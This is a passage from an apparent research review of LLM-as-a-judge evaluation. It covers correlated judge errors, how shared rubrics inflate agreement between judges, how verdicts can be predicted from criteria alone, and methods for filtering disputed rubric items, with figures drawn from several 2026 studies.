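| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging judges' scores helped on every rubric, but five judges already gave most of the possible gain. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the held-out person. On the other rubrics, extrapolation suggests that even an unlimited panel would do worse than one person, though the gap for hallucinations is too small to be sure of.

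The formula for averaging correlated errors explains why adding more judges eventually helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide how two short statements relate, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges.

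All nine models also gave the same answer on 319 items, but on 29 of these they contradicted the human majority. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all contradict the majority on the same item, so the models' unanimity is weaker evidence of agreement with people than it looks. The items are very short, and Kohli chose to include many on which people disagreed, so the rate could differ for reports.

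### Agreement that comes from the rubric itself

Judges can also agree because they received the same rubric. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade responses to 100 writing tasks. In one condition, each judge recalled what it knew about the kind of text, listed its own likely biases, wrote its own rubric and then graded. In another, all three used the same five dimension names (content, style, structure, language and creativity), but each wrote its own scoring criteria.

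| Average correlation between judges | Texts by DeepSeek-R1 | Texts by Qwen3-235B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge's own rubric | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.239 |
| Shared dimension names, own criteria | 0.543 | 0.702 | 0.623 |

Sharing the names accounts for (0.623 − 0.239)/0.623 = 62% of the agreement in the second row, which is apparently where the paper gets its claim that rubric structure restores 62% of total agreement. Sharing the complete rubric added little. For Gemini and GPT-5.1, the only pair with results in every condition, the correlation rose from 0.588 to 0.606 on DeepSeek's texts and fell from 0.680 to 0.649 on Qwen's.

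Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement between judges is an artefact of the rubric. But judges that write different rubrics are scoring different qualities. One might score a horror story on psychological ambiguity and another on pacing, so their scores could differ even if both were perfectly accurate. Low agreement between judges with different rubrics therefore doesn't show that judges with a shared rubric are wrong.

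Compared with a shared checklist, recalling domain knowledge raised the correlation between judges by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable judges converge in education and academic writing because these fields have settled standards, while literary taste varies. This is plausible, but each field had only 12 to 19 tasks, and a correlation of 0.6 measured on 16 texts has a standard error of about 0.16. The gains are also hard to reconcile with the overall results, in which agreement fell by 0.22 for DeepSeek's texts and 0.14 for Qwen's.

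One case in the study shows how grading might improve while agreement between judges falls. The text was an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China whose business model the government had banned in 2021. With the checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. After the models recalled knowledge about the field, Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, both citing the ban, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The study had no human grades, so it can't show that the knowledge-based scores were more accurate in general.

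Judges might also agree because they respond to the wording of a criterion more than to the text they are grading. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the graded replies, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also did better than chance on criteria from ResearchRubrics.

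Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most medical replies recommend seeing a doctor, for example, but few give an exact dose. The predictability therefore does not show that the judge ignored the replies, and Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a cause.

They also tested the judge more directly in two ways. In the first test, a model wrote one reply to meet a criterion and another to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, while coin flips would get 25%. In the second, the reply stayed the same and a model reversed the criterion's meaning. The judge's verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one set of replies and 32.2% for another.

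These results are weak evidence about current judges, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a model of similar size wrote the altered replies and criteria. A reply can also fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, a reply that gives no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". In most of the reversed cases, the judge marked both versions as not met.

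### Dropping disputed items

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use disagreement between judges to delete items instead of rewriting them, and they report better agreement with people. If all the judges agree about an item on a of n texts, the item's score is

(1 + a)/(2 + n)

and the strictest version of the method keeps items that score at least 0.80. With ten texts, an item on which the judges agree nine times scores 10/12 = 0.83 and stays. One on which they agree eight times scores 9/12 = 0.75 and goes.

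This is less strict than an earlier method that required unanimous verdicts on every text. If three judges each make independent errors on 4.5% of verdicts, they agree on any one text with probability 0.955³ + 0.045³ = 0.87, but on all ten texts with probability 0.87¹⁰ = 0.25. The earlier method would therefore discard three quarters of the items even if all of them were equally clear.

The human labels came from JudgmentBench, a set of 30 legal tasks with rubrics by legal experts. Kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and the human ones rose from 0.604 without filtering to 0.743 with the strictest filter. It also rose on two sets of financial tasks, but an LLM supplied the correct answers there, so those results are further evidence only that models agree with each other.

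Deleting an item has one advantage over rewriting it, which is that nobody has to choose between its possible meanings. In the bus example, deletion can't make all the judges require a figure. People may also disagree about the items that divide the judges, in which case deletion removes noise from both the judges' scores and the human scores.

However, much of the gain could come from removing unclear items. Suppose judges match people on 90% of verdicts for 60 clear items and 65% for 40 unclear ones, so that overall agreement is 80%. Deleting the unclear items raises agreement to 90% without changing any verdicts. Han and Kim's judges scored the same dimensions of the same texts before and after the edits, so their agreement with people could not rise in this way. The two findings are therefore compatible.

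Other details weaken the result. On the legal tasks, an item's consistency score correlated at only 0.127 with its agreement with human labels, so it explains less than 2% of the variation in that agreement. Chen and colleagues don't report how many legal items survived the filter. They say the filter needs no human labels, but in another test on the same tasks they used a five-member panel of people and LLMs. If that panel also supplied the consistency scores, human verdicts helped choose the items and part of the gain is circular. The method also needs at least three judges, and it brought no gain on HealthBench, where they used two.

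A better test would be whether the shorter rubric's totals come closer to people's overall judgements of the texts. Agreement on single items is a poor substitute, as the original study of the legal tasks shows. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended quality levels, then had 51 lawyers either score them with the rubrics or choose the better of two. Rankings from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from their rubric totals, so a judge that copied every lawyer's verdict on every item would still have ranked the answers badly.

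The contrast is smaller for individual judgements. The lawyers put a pair in the intended order 66.9% of the time when they chose directly and 54.2% of the time when they scored with rubrics, counting ties as half. The better answers also tended to be longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length is associated with about two thirds of the margin by which direct choices beat chance.

When Chen and colleagues compared answers at different quality levels on single items from their rubrics, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. A consistency filter would not fix this, because judges can easily agree on an item that every answer meets, even though it doesn't help rank the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore add a separate step that picks the items that best separate the systems under test.

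*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, deletes such items directly, along with those that all 16 tested models fail and those on which a judge's verdict changes between identical runs. It also deletes any item that the two top-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring one passes, assuming that the verdict is the wrong way round. This is risky because such an item may be the only one in the rubric that detects a fault the best models share.
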